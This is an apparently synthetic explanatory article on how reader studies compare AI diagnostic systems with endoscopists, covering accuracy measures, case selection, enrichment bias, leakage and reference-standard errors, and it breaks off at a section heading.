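# How reader studies compare AI diagnostic systems with expert endoscopists, and what they show about clinical value

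## What a reader study compares and which question it answers

In an endoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the inside of the gut with a camera on a flexible tube. A gastroscopy covers the oesophagus, the stomach and the first part of the small bowel, and a colonoscopy covers the large bowel. Much of the skill is in interpreting the images, because an early cancer may appear only as slight redness or a shallow dent. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained AI systems to interpret the same images and have often evaluated them with reader studies.

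In a reader study, an AI system and a group of doctors, the readers, interpret the same endoscopic images or videos. Researchers score both against a reference standard, the method used to establish the correct diagnosis. For a suspected cancer, this is usually a pathologist's examination of the tissue. Reader studies need no new patients and put nobody at risk, which helps explain their popularity. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 review of 56 cancer studies, found that 40 of them had assessed a model's "clinical utility" by comparing it with clinicians. Endoscopists made up 204 of the 499 clinicians involved. The term "clinical utility" overstates what these comparisons show, because they measure how accurately people and software interpret images, not how patients fare.

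### What an endoscopist decides

During an examination, the endoscopist has to find a lesion (any patch of abnormal tissue), judge what it is, and decide whether to take a biopsy (a small tissue sample), remove the lesion, or leave it alone. The most important judgement is often whether the lesion is neoplastic, meaning a cancer or a growth that could become one. Judging this by eye, without waiting for tissue analysis, is called optical diagnosis.

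A reliable optical diagnosis would change how doctors handle very small polyps in the bowel. Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing endoscopist diagnosis of colorectal polyps assisted by artificial intelligence*, name two strategies that AI developers have in mind. Under "resect-and-discard", the doctor removes the polyp and throws it away without sending it to a pathologist. Under "diagnose-and-leave", the doctor leaves a polyp in place if it looks harmless.

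AI can help find lesions or judge them, and these two uses need different tests. Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks possible lesions, while computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) classifies lesions, for example as neoplastic or not. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats them as separate kinds of device. Its guidance on testing CADe for radiology images, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), excludes CADx. The guidance doesn't cover endoscopy either, but most of its reasoning about readers applies there.

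CADx and CADe systems are scored differently. A CADx system classifies a lesion it is given, so each lesion counts as right or wrong. A CADe system can put marks anywhere, including several on one image, so researchers have to decide what counts as a correct negative. Some use images that contain no lesion. Others don't count negatives and instead report the number of false marks per set of images.

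### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

Suppose a CADx system classifies 200 lesions, and pathology shows that 80 are neoplastic and 120 are not. The system labels 72 of the neoplastic lesions and 18 of the non-neoplastic lesions as positive.

| | Neoplastic | Not neoplastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| AI negative | 8 | 102 | 110 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

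Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the AI classifies as diseased, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it classifies as disease-free, here 102 of 120, or 85%. Both are calculated from the columns of the table, while the predictive values are calculated from the rows. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct, 72 of 90, or 80%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are correct, 102 of 110, or 93%. Predictive values also depend on how common the disease is among the cases, so the 80% and 93% hold only where 40% of lesions are neoplastic.

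Which number matters depends on what the doctor does next. If a negative call means leaving the polyp in place, the negative predictive value (NPV) matters most. Even with an NPV of 93%, eight neoplastic lesions would be left in place.

Even specialists mix these measures up. One early gastric cancer system marked 232 lesions as cancer, of which 71 were cancer, a PPV of 30.6%. *Current Status of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Systems for Gastric Cancer*, a 2022 review, lists this figure as the system's specificity. About seven in ten of the system's alarms were false, but a specificity of 30.6% would mean that about seven in ten healthy cases set off an alarm, which would be far worse.

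Most AI systems produce a score, and the developers choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. With a lower threshold, the AI in the example might catch 76 of the 80 neoplastic lesions but wrongly flag 36 of the 120 others, which would raise its sensitivity to 95% and reduce its specificity to 70%. Each such pair of sensitivity and specificity is called an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity for every possible threshold. The area under it runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, and equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen disease-free one. A doctor who answers only yes or no has a single point on the same plot. The AI's sensitivity is therefore hard to compare with the doctor's unless their specificities are close.

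### From one gastric cancer system to "AI versus experts"

In 2018, Toshiaki Hirasawa and colleagues in Japan reported the first AI system of this type for detecting gastric cancer. They trained a convolutional neural network, a kind of AI that learns visual patterns from labelled pictures, on 13,584 endoscopic images. They then tested it on 2,296 images from 69 consecutive patients, who had 77 cancers in total. *Deep learning for gastroscopic images* reports that it found 71 of the 77, a sensitivity of 92.2%, and took 47 seconds to analyse the whole set. This figure measures standalone performance, the accuracy of the AI's output with no doctor involved. Every patient in the test had cancer. No endoscopists read the test images, so the study doesn't show how well doctors would have done on them.

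Wu and colleagues published *A deep neural network improves endoscopic detection of early gastric cancer* in 2019. According to *A New Dawn for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2021 review, their system was more accurate than expert endoscopists (92.5% against 89.7%). Its sensitivity was nearly the same as theirs (94% against 93.9%), so the gain came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. Horiuchi and colleagues tested a system on videos against 11 experts. According to *Deep learning for gastroscopic images*, the AI was more accurate than two of them, less accurate than one, and not clearly different from the other eight. *A New Dawn* mentions only the two experts who were less accurate than the AI.

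The largest of these early reader studies came from Hirasawa's group. In *Detecting early gastric cancer*, Ikenoyama, Hirasawa and colleagues reused the 2018 training images and compared the network with 67 endoscopists on 2,940 images, 209 of which showed an early cancer.

| Per image | AI | 67 endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 58.4% | 31.9% |
| Specificity | 87.3% | 97.2% |
| PPV | 26.0% | 46.2% |
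| NPV | 96.5% | 94.9% |

The AI detected more early cancers in less time, as the paper concluded. It flagged about 122 of the cancer images, compared with 67 for the average endoscopist, but also raised roughly 270 more false alarms. Because the two were working at very different operating points, the 26.5-percentage-point gap in sensitivity mixes any difference in their ability to separate cancer from healthy stomach with the AI's greater readiness to call cancer. To compare that ability, the study would need to raise the AI's threshold until its specificity matched the endoscopists' 97.2%, and then compare sensitivities.

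In *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, published in the BMJ, Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) reviewed papers of this sort from across medicine up to mid-2019. They found 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with at least one expert. Only nine collected their data prospectively, and six tested the AI in a real clinical setting. The median number of experts was four. The reviewers rated 58 of the 81 studies at high risk of bias, yet 61 abstracts described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians. Of the 23 abstracts that called the AI superior, none mentioned that prospective trials were still needed.

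The audit provides limited direct evidence about endoscopy because only five of its 81 studies came from gastroenterology. Those five concerned the nature of bowel polyps, the depth of cancers in the oesophagus and stomach, and a form of gastritis. None tested the detection of early gastric cancer. The reviewers also caution that their bias checklist was designed for conventional prediction models. Still, small expert panels, stored images and confident abstracts are easy to find in the endoscopy literature.

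### Four comparisons and the claim each supports

"AI versus doctors" can refer to at least four different comparisons, and a good result in one does not imply a good result in another.

| Comparison | What the study sets side by side | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone against experts | The AI's output and the experts' readings of the same cases | On cases like these, the AI interprets images as accurately as these experts |
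| Experts aided against unaided | Readings with and without sight of the AI's output | Seeing the output makes such readers more accurate |
| AI acting alone against a doctor using AI | Diagnoses during live procedures | In this setting, the AI does as well without the doctor's judgement as with it |
| AI-assisted care against usual care | The later health of patients in each group | Patients do better when their doctors use the AI |

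The comparisons in the top two rows can use the same set of images. In *Diagnosis and segmentation effect of the ME-NBI-based deep learning model*, a 2023 study of magnified stomach images taken under filtered light, six endoscopists classified 100 images. The AI was right on 88.0%, the three senior endoscopists on 72.7% and the three juniors on 62.7%. At least two weeks later, the same doctors classified the images again with the AI's help. This second reading is needed because doctors who use the AI may not match its accuracy. They can overrule it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. For live colonoscopy, Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln (2025), in *Implementation strategies to optimize diagnostic accuracy of computer-assisted optical polyp diagnosis*, call the clinical benefit of CADx "questionable" because assisted optical diagnosis had not improved on unassisted diagnosis.

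Letting the AI diagnose without a doctor is a separate proposal that needs its own test. Djinbachian and colleagues randomly assigned colonoscopy patients in Montreal to have their polyps diagnosed either by the CADx system alone or by endoscopists who had consulted it. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*, a review from September 2026, reports that the AI alone was non-inferior, meaning no worse than the assisted endoscopists by more than a set margin. The review adds that overall accuracy was limited, and that matching a modest comparator does not make a method safe. That seems right. The trial supports the claim that the doctor's input added little, but it does not show whether either method was good enough to replace the pathologist.

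An autonomous system can perform much worse in a clinic than on stored images. The clearest example in Nagendran and colleagues is an AI for diagnosing childhood cataracts, which was 98% accurate in a non-randomised study. In a later randomised trial in ordinary eye clinics, its accuracy was 87%, compared with 99% for senior consultants.

Most randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy don't answer the question in the bottom row of the table, which is the hardest to answer. Schöler, Alavanja and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, randomised patients at a Swedish hospital to colonoscopy with or without AI. They measured the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp. In an earlier trial of 1,058 patients, which Nagendran and colleagues describe, AI raised the ADR from 20%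 to 29%. It also raised the number of hyperplastic polyps found, which are mostly harmless, from 52 to 114. Such a trial shows that doctors find more polyps with AI, but a longer and much larger study is needed to learn whether fewer patients develop cancer.

### Fixing the question before collecting cases

The claim a reader study can support depends on what it compares, so investigators have to choose the comparison before they gather any images. Under the FDA guidance, endpoints depend on the device's intended use and should be fixed before the evaluation begins. In practice, investigators have to write down who will use the system, on which patients and for what task, what the doctor will do with its output, and whether the study aims to show that the AI is better or only that it is no worse.

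The readers in a study should match the system's intended users. Nagendran and colleagues point out that including non-experts can lower the human average and make the AI look better by comparison, and that authors should make it clear if a system is meant for juniors. In the study by Ikenoyama and colleagues, the 33 board-certified endoscopists had a sensitivity of 37.2%, compared with 26.9% for the 34 without certification. The AI's sensitivity was 26.5 percentage points higher than that of the full group, but only about 21 points higher than that of the certified doctors. The full group is a fair comparator for a tool that would support less experienced doctors, but not for a claim that the AI is better than experts.

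A usable question specifies the patients, the task and the resulting action together, and it can be very narrow. *A Narrative Review on the Role of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* summarises a study by Rondonotti and colleagues of polyps of 5 mm or less in the rectum and the neighbouring part of the colon. With AI assistance, the endoscopist judged whether each polyp was an adenoma, and the proposed action was to leave the non-adenomas in place. A question this specific, unlike "Can AI diagnose polyps?", makes it possible to work out which errors matter and which accuracy figure to put first.

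The last choice is whether to test for superiority or non-inferiority. Skipping it often leads researchers to treat the lack of a significant difference as showing that AI and doctors perform equally well, when it is only weak evidence of that. *Deep learning for detecting early gastric cancer with white-light endoscopy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled comparisons between AI and endoscopists, found no significant difference in sensitivity, and called the two comparable. But its odds ratio of 2.21 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 5.69, so the data are consistent with an AI slightly worse than the endoscopists and with one that has more than five times their odds of detecting a cancer.

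*Artificial intelligence versus expert endoscopists for diagnosis of gastric cancer* (Niikura, Aoki and colleagues, 2021) used a non-inferiority margin of five percentage points, set in a protocol published beforehand. The AI identified 49 of 49 patients with cancer, and two experts identified 48 of 51 in a separate, matched group. The difference of 5.9 points had a confidence interval from −0.6 to 12.3, which excludes a five-point deficit but includes zero, so the paper claims non-inferiority but not superiority. This statistical approach is exemplary, but the choice of outcome is less so. A patient counted as diagnosed if the AI's box overlapped the true lesion on even one image, so a program that drew a box around the whole of every image would also have scored 100%. None of the listed outcomes counts false alarms among the 400 patients without cancer.

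## Assembling the test cases

In a reader study, a case is the photograph, video clip or whole examination on which a reader gives a single verdict. The same AI can look nearly perfect on one set of cases and barely usable on another, so its score means little without knowing how the researchers chose the cases.

Much of the vocabulary for this comes from the FDA's 2022 guidance for radiology, whose reader-study methods endoscopy researchers can borrow.

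### Consecutive or hand-picked patients

One approach the FDA accepts is to take every consecutive patient at each site who meets criteria written in advance. The usual alternative is to search a hospital's archive for suitable pictures, which risks selection bias, a sample that doesn't represent the patients the device is for. An archive has labelled pictures only of lesions that somebody noticed. *Evaluation of computer-aided detection for gastric cancer* (Yasuda, Ando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 22% of small polyps. Those polyps, presumably the harder ones, are missing from a test built from an archive.

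Mammography researchers have a partial remedy. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) included some mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal a year or two before screening found the cancer, although the tumour was visible in hindsight. Endoscopy units that keep full recordings could likewise draw test cases from earlier examinations in which a lesion was missed.

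Yasuda and colleagues worked at a Japanese hospital that keeps its examination videos. They went frame by frame through the videos of 105 consecutive patients who had a gastroscopy with a commercial CADe system, and counted the boxes it drew. The system marked all 18 early cancers that the doctors knew about, so a study limited to those lesions would have reported only a sensitivity of 100%. But the system also drew an average of 6.2 false boxes per examination, and under ordinary white light only five of its 801 boxes marked a cancer.

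### Still images, clips and whole recordings

Still images are plentiful and easy to collect, but doctors usually photograph a lesion only after they have noticed something and cleaned the view. Video clips add movement, changes of angle and some bad frames. Only full recordings include the long stretches of normal lining, where anything marked as a lesion is a false alarm.

For the preprint *Diagnostic Accuracy for Gastric Cancer, Adenoma, and Intestinal Metaplasia*, researchers took one representative still and one edited five-second clip from each of 1,570 cases. The cases included 226 cancers, 282 adenomas and 297 cases of intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that raises the risk of cancer. Six trainees with less than three years' experience read both the stills and the clips, with and without AI.

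| | Stills | Five-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, accuracy on focal lesions | 91.31% | 92.51% |
| Trainees unaided, accuracy | 74.80% | 74.80% |
| Trainees with AI, accuracy | 86.84% | 86.84% |
| Trainees unaided, area under the ROC curve | 0.742 | 0.796 |
| Trainees with AI, area under the ROC curve | 0.860 | 0.900 |

With AI, accuracy on adenomas rose from 44.86% to 64.95% on still images and 63.77% on video clips. Accuracy on intestinal metaplasia rose from 66.36% to 86.48% on stills and 89.30% on clips.

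The readers' unaided accuracy is exactly the same in both formats, overall and for adenoma and metaplasia separately. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since six people reading 1,570 cases make 9,420 decisions per format. Perhaps one set of unaided readings was used for both formats, or somebody copied a column, though the areas under the curve do differ.

A later abstract of the study, by Lee and colleagues, doesn't clear this up. It has 1,584 cases, and unaided accuracy is again identical for stills and video, now at 74.92%. The number of non-neoplastic lesions has dropped from 413 to 90, yet the AI's accuracy on focal lesions is the same to two decimal places. Both versions support a gain of about 12 points for trainees who see the AI's output, but they don't help much in deciding whether stills are easier than video.

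Even the five-second clips test only part of an endoscopist's job. An editor chose the footage, so the trainees only had to say what each lesion was after someone else had found it.

### Which images to throw away

Researchers discard some images from most sets before testing. In *GI-Bench*, Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a test from stills taken at a Shanghai hospital. They excluded images with severe blur, overexposure or obstruction, and removed or relabelled ambiguous ones. Mizutani and colleagues (2025) kept 500 of 21,281 stills.

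Excluding poor images is partly reasonable, since nobody can diagnose a lesion through a lens covered in mucus. But detection systems make many of their errors on such images. In the recordings that Yasuda and colleagues reviewed, the false boxes fell on glare, bubbles, stains, folds and traces of digested blood, among other things. Excluding poor images therefore removes many false alarms, and the resulting specificity will be a poor guide to performance in hospitals with worse images, which may include community hospitals.

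Researchers can defend an exclusion rule if they set it before testing starts and the person applying it hasn't seen the AI's output. The paper should report how many images they removed for each reason. If the device rejects poor frames on its own, the researchers should test it on every frame and count the rejections, because a doctor using it will see gaps in its output.

*QUAIDE* (2024) gives 18 recommendations for endoscopy AI studies done before clinical use. Thirty-two endoscopists and computer scientists voted on the recommendations, with 80% agreement as the threshold. According to INESC TEC's *Portuguese among international experts who have launched standards*, they include using data of diverse quality and avoiding bias in patient selection.

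### How many diseased cases

Few people screened for gastric cancer have it, even where the disease is relatively common. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence‐Assisted Endoscopy on Screening for Upper Gastrointestinal Cancer* cites detection rates of 0.30% to 0.87% at Japanese screening facilities. At those rates, a study would need about 11,500 to 33,000 consecutive patients to collect 100 cancers. Researchers therefore add diseased cases, a practice called enrichment. In the preprint with stills and clips, cancers made up 14% of the cases, more than 16 times the highest of those detection rates.

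The FDA permits enrichment, but it distorts the predictive values. In the earlier worked example, the system had 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and its PPV was 80% when 40% of lesions were neoplastic. Among 10,000 people of whom 50 have cancer, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would detect 45 cancers and produce about 1,490 false positives, for a PPV of 3%. Anyone quoting a predictive value from an enriched set has to recalculate it using a prevalence (the share of people who have the disease) from outside the study.

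Readers also call more cancers if they sense that every third case is one, which the FDA calls context bias. The best measurements of this effect come from mammography. *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies* (Gallas, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports five reader studies, each with 20 radiologists, that used images from a large screening trial. The researchers told the radiologists roughly what mix of cases to expect. The table gives the results for digital mammograms in the three studies with an ordinary mix of healthy women, and in the original trial.

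| Setting | Share with cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 0.8% | 57% | 91% | 0.78 |
| Laboratory | 10.6% | 68% | 61% | 0.70 |
| Laboratory | 26.6% | 72% | 59% | 0.72 |
| Laboratory | 45.6% | 75% | 53% | 0.71 |

Across the laboratory studies, the area under the curve barely changed, while sensitivity rose and specificity fell. The radiologists distinguished cancer from healthy tissue about equally well in each study, but they became more willing to call a case cancer. The much larger jump between the trial and the laboratory has other possible causes. The laboratory readers had no earlier mammograms to compare, they saw differently processed images, and their answers did not affect any patient's care.

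Evans and colleagues came closer to testing this directly. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. With these included, about 1% of cases had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 added mammograms in one sitting in a laboratory. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the practice had missed 30% of the same cancers at work. False alarms rose from 20% at work to 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at work were found by all six laboratory readers. The researchers acknowledge that here too the setting changed along with the prevalence, but they doubt that motivation explains the result, since people should try harder when they think the patients are real. Willis (2012) found that junior doctors' x-ray readings also depended on prevalence, and thought the doctors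 were adjusting their threshold based on the cases they had just seen.

Enriching a test set with cancers changes how doctors judge the cases, but not how an AI with a fixed threshold does. It probably makes the doctors look more sensitive and less specific than they are at work. An AI that beats experts on specificity in a heavily enriched set may therefore owe part of its lead to the set, while on sensitivity the bias favours the doctors. The size of the shift in mammography may not carry over to endoscopy, but there is no obvious reason why the mechanism would be limited to mammography.

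### Hard cases, missing cases and equipment

Researchers can also make a set harder through a stress test, in which they add cases that are more difficult than usual but still within the device's intended use, such as small polyps for a general polyp detector. In one of Gallas and colleagues' mammography studies, about 26% of the cases were cancers, and nearly all the healthy women had been asked to have further tests after their original mammogram. For digital images, the area under the curve was 0.65, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary mix of cases, and specificity was 41% instead of 59%.

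The FDA encourages stress tests because they require fewer cases to measure performance in important subgroups. It also warns that if AI helps most with difficult lesions, a test set with many of them will exaggerate the benefit. It recommends against choosing extra cases based on how the device performs on them, because a developer could then pick cases that produce the result it wants.

Spectrum bias arises when a test set lacks whole kinds of patient or lesion. A gastric cancer set made up of large, ulcerated tumours can't show how well a system detects flat early ones. Missing kinds of healthy stomach matter as well. Yasuda and colleagues counted an average of 5.1 false boxes under white light in patients who had never had *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that inflames the stomach, compared with 8.9 in patients with a past infection and 10.6 in those with a current one. The average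 for all patients was 7.7, so testing only people who had never been infected would have cut the false alarms by about a third.

The imaging mode had an effect of similar size. The average number of false boxes fell from 7.7 under white light to 3.5 under linked-colour imaging, a mode on the manufacturer's endoscopes that exaggerates differences in colour. These results all came from one company's equipment in one hospital, so they don't establish how well the software works with another processor or light source.

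The FDA recommends reporting results by lesion type, size, location and imaging hardware, with enough cases in the important groups to give a usable estimate. Ten lesions in a group are too few. If the AI detects nine of ten flat cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 56% to almost 100%.

### Images, lesions or patients

A false-positive rate of 10% per image can mean a false alarm in almost every examination. Suppose an examination produces 40 images of a healthy stomach, and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, so about 98.5% of such examinations would include at least one. The AI in the study by Ikenoyama and colleagues had a slightly higher false-positive rate per image, 12.7%.

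Frames from a real examination aren't independent. Neighbouring frames show the same fold or bubble from almost the same angle, and all 40 show the same patient's stomach, inflamed or not. If the 40 images showed only eight distinct views, and the AI was either right on every image of a view or wrong on every one, 57% of examinations would have a false alarm. If it was either right on all 40 images or wrong on all 40, the figure would be 10%. The average is four false alarms per examination in every case, because dependence changes only how they cluster. Researchers therefore can't calculate the rate per examination from the rate per image alone. They have to run the AI on whole examinations and count how many have a false alarm.

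The same arithmetic inflates sensitivity. Ikenoyama's AI detected cancer in 58.4% of the images that showed it. If a study counted a cancer as found when the AI flagged at least one of four independent images of it, the same system's sensitivity would be 97%.

The FDA says the unit of analysis should follow from the system's intended use and its effect on care. For a system that tells the doctor where to take a biopsy, this suggests reporting lesions found and false alarms per examination. Per-image figures are useful to engineers, but they make a study look bigger than it is, because a thousand frames from ten patients carry far less information than data from a thousand patients.

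### Leakage and worn-out test sets

Leakage happens when information about the test cases reaches the AI during development. In endoscopy, the easiest way to cause it is to pool all the frames and split them at random into training and test sets. Frames taken a fraction of a second apart then end up in different sets, and the AI gets credit for recognising a lesion it saw in a nearly identical frame during training. Splitting by patient before doing anything else prevents this, and testing on patients from a later period or another hospital is stricter still. Using the test cases to choose the AI's threshold is a less obvious form of leakage.

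A test set also becomes less reliable when a team reuses it to choose between versions of its software. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on the same 100 cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 85%. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 91% by luck. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller, but picking the best score never biases the estimate downward.

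The FDA discourages testing a retrained system on cases used in earlier tests. For teams that want to reuse some, it suggests drawing them at random from a growing database, capping how often any case appears, logging each use and letting developers see only summary results. It also wants separate results for the old and new cases. If the system does clearly better on the old ones, the team has probably tuned it to them.

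### General vision-language models

These precautions depend on knowing what the AI was trained on. Outside researchers usually don't know this for general vision-language models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, which take images and text and answer in words. Their training data includes vast amounts of web content. If that data included a public endoscopy image and its diagnosis, a correct answer may come from memory, a problem known as contamination.

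Zhu and colleagues used their own hospital's archive, which makes this less likely. They asked 12 models, three junior endoscopists and three trainees where each picture was taken, what it showed and what to do next. They scored diagnosis by macro-F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV for each condition and averages the results, with a maximum of 1. The best models scored 0.641, the trainees 0.492 and the junior endoscopists 0.727. The models did worse at locating lesions. Their boxes overlapped the experts' by at most 0.345 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the trainees and junior endoscopists scored more than 0.506. The models' reports were more readable than the doctors' but contained more factual errors.

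The paper describes the best models as having "rivaled" the junior endoscopists on diagnosis, since the difference wasn't statistically significant. The endoscopists scored 0.086 higher on a set of 60 pictures. Each of 20 conditions had three pictures, so swallowed objects appeared as often as early gastric cancers. Every picture showed an abnormality that somebody had already found, so the test can't measure false alarms in healthy patients.

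The team plans to publish the images and runs a public leaderboard. Others will be able to check the work, but later models may train on the images, and developers can keep resubmitting until they rank higher. Keeping some of the images private would help.

Whole examinations are harder for these models. *Large Language Model‐Driven Analysis and Report Generation of Endoscopy Videos* describes a pilot in which five endoscopists rated the reports Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on five complete gastroscopy videos. They judged the description of lesions adequate in four of 25 ratings. When the researchers showed the model the same videos with another AI's marks on the screen, its accuracy in recognising anatomical landmarks fell from 55% to 33%. Five patients are too few for firm conclusions, but on-screen boxes and text are evidently part of the test case, and researchers should say whether they removed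 them.

Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *From Generalist to Specialist* (2026) includes sample answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and shows a different flaw in the cases. The reference descriptions give sizes such as 0.1 cm and 1.6 cm, while the models' answers sometimes list the size as "unspecified". That may be the most accurate answer for a single still image with nothing to show scale.

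### Spotting a flattering case set

The quickest check a reader can make on a published test set is to calculate the accuracy a program would get by always giving the most common answer. In *Performance of large language models in the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 96.2% accuracy with zero specificity on a yes-or-no task with 132 cases, because it answered yes every time and yes was correct in 127 of them. On another task, only ten of the 132 cases were positive. Claude Opus 4 found three of them and Gemini found seven, but Claude had the higher accuracy (94.7% against 91.7%) because it had no false positives among the 122 negative cases.

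The next step is to trace the numbers from the patients examined to the images in the final test. A paper that starts with "we selected 500 images" leaves out the important steps before that selection. The number of images per patient shows how much of the sample is repetition, and comparing the dates and hospitals of the training and test cases gives a first idea of the risk of leakage.

The doctors' unaided scores also help show how hard the test cases are. If ordinary endoscopists get nearly everything right, the lesions were probably obvious, and an AI that matches them has only done well on easy cases. If experts do far worse than they would at work, the set may be a stress test that isn't labeled as one, or the test may leave out information doctors normally use, such as movement or the patient's history.

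A study of a detection system also needs complete examinations of people with no abnormalities, including footage with bubbles, to estimate how often the system would interrupt a doctor with a false alarm.

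## Deciding what counts as the correct diagnosis

If the reference standard in a reader study is wrong about a lesion, correct diagnoses of that lesion count as errors. In endoscopy, investigators usually choose between the hospital's own pathology report, a central review of the same slides, a panel of experts who look at the images, and follow-up of the patient. The FDA asks investigators to justify the choice. If clinicians decide the diagnosis, it also asks how many there were, how qualified they were, what they knew about the patient and how they settled disagreements.

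### What each reference standard misses

Studies usually take the local pathology report as the correct diagnosis because it already exists. The report describes only the tissue that reached the slide. *Development and validation of a predictive model for pathological upgrading* notes that biopsy forceps often take only a small part of a lesion and can miss a more advanced area. Removing the whole lesion helps, but a laboratory can lose a tiny polyp or cut it in the wrong place. Huang, Dimbu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors*, cite a study of polyps of 3 mm or less that expert endoscopists had confidently called adenomas. Pathologists reported up to 15% of them as normal bowel lining.

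Pathologists also disagree about what is on the slide. In *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Digital System for Histologic Classification*, 15 pathologists classified 100 slides of bowel polyps under the microscope and got 73.9% right. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Huang and colleagues cite kappas of 0.67 to 0.89 for telling neoplastic from hyperplastic polyps, and 0.44 for sessile serrated lesions, which look much like hyperplastic polyps but can become cancer.

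In a central review, independent specialists read the slides again. This evens out differences between hospitals, but it often covers only some of the slides and can't correct for tissue that the forceps missed.

An expert panel doesn't need tissue, so it can also judge lesions that the doctor left in place. But the panel sees the same images as the readers and the AI, so all of them may miss a cancer that looks harmless. A study with this reference standard can't show that an AI is better than experts, because every disagreement with the panel counts as an error.

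Follow-up can reveal disease in patients whose first examination was negative, including lesions that nobody saw at the time. The FDA cites a lack of follow-up as an example of incomplete ground truth. However, follow-up is slow, and some patients never come back. A cancer found two years later may also have developed after the first examination.

### How reference errors distort the score of a perfect test

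In the earlier worked example, 80 of the 200 lesions are truly neoplastic and 120 are not. If pathology has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, it correctly labels 72 of the 80 neoplastic lesions and wrongly labels 12 of the other 120 as neoplastic. The study therefore counts 84 lesions as neoplastic and 116 as non-neoplastic. An AI that is right every time agrees with pathology on 72 of the 84 and 108 of the 116.

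| | True sensitivity and specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect AI | 100%, 100% | 85.7% | 93.1% |
| AI whose errors are unrelated to pathology's | 90%, 90% | 78.6% | 84.5% |
| AI that repeats every pathology error | 90%, 90% | 100% | 100% |

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy suggests that doctors may leave tiny polyps in the lower bowel in place if optical diagnosis reaches 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, according to *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*. When AI is scored against pathology, a system that diagnosed every polyp correctly would fail that test because its answers would be marked wrong wherever pathology was mistaken, while a system that copied pathology's mistakes would pass.

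The measured sensitivity of a perfect test equals the reference standard's PPV, so it falls as the disease becomes rarer. In the earlier screening example, with 50 cancers among 10,000 people, this reference standard would correctly identify 45 cancers and wrongly diagnose cancer in 995 healthy people. A perfect AI would flag only the 45 real cancers among those 1,040 positives, so its measured sensitivity would be 4.3%. Pathologists' specificity for cancer is much higher than 90%, but a large Chinese trial found that the problem can be nearly this bad for milder changes.

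Some of this distortion cancels out when a study compares two tests. In the simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference standard strongly biased the difference between two tests only if one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. This situation could easily arise when an AI is trained on and tested against one hospital's pathology reports, then compared with doctors from elsewhere.

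Investigators can correct for reference errors if they know how common the errors are. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas for this. If the reference standard labels A cases positive and B cases negative, and its own sensitivity and specificity are Se and Sp, the true number of diseased cases is

(A × Sp − B × (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1).

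With A = 84, B = 116 and both accuracies at 0.9, this gives 64 / 0.8 = 80, which is correct. Further formulas correct the AI's sensitivity and specificity. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* explains that such corrections usually assume that the test and the reference standard err independently. That assumption is doubtful in endoscopy. A poor view or an ambiguous lesion can cause both to be wrong about the same case, so it is better to improve the reference standard than to correct for its errors.

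A reader study's conclusion can change with the reference standard, as a small study of knee x-rays shows. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 images, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. The AI was trained on the same public database that supplied the original answers. When the students were scored against those answers, the AI's help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a significant gain. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees judged 23 of the 50 images to be indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant.

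Some of that change comes from having fewer images, since the odds ratios were fairly close (1.23 and 1.16). The gain also stayed non-significant when the researchers put the 23 images back and counted them all as healthy or all as diseased, which is better evidence that the labels mattered. The new panel was not clearly more reliable than the database, since its members' first, independent yes-or-no judgements agreed with a kappa of only 0.38.

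### Lesions without a tissue diagnosis

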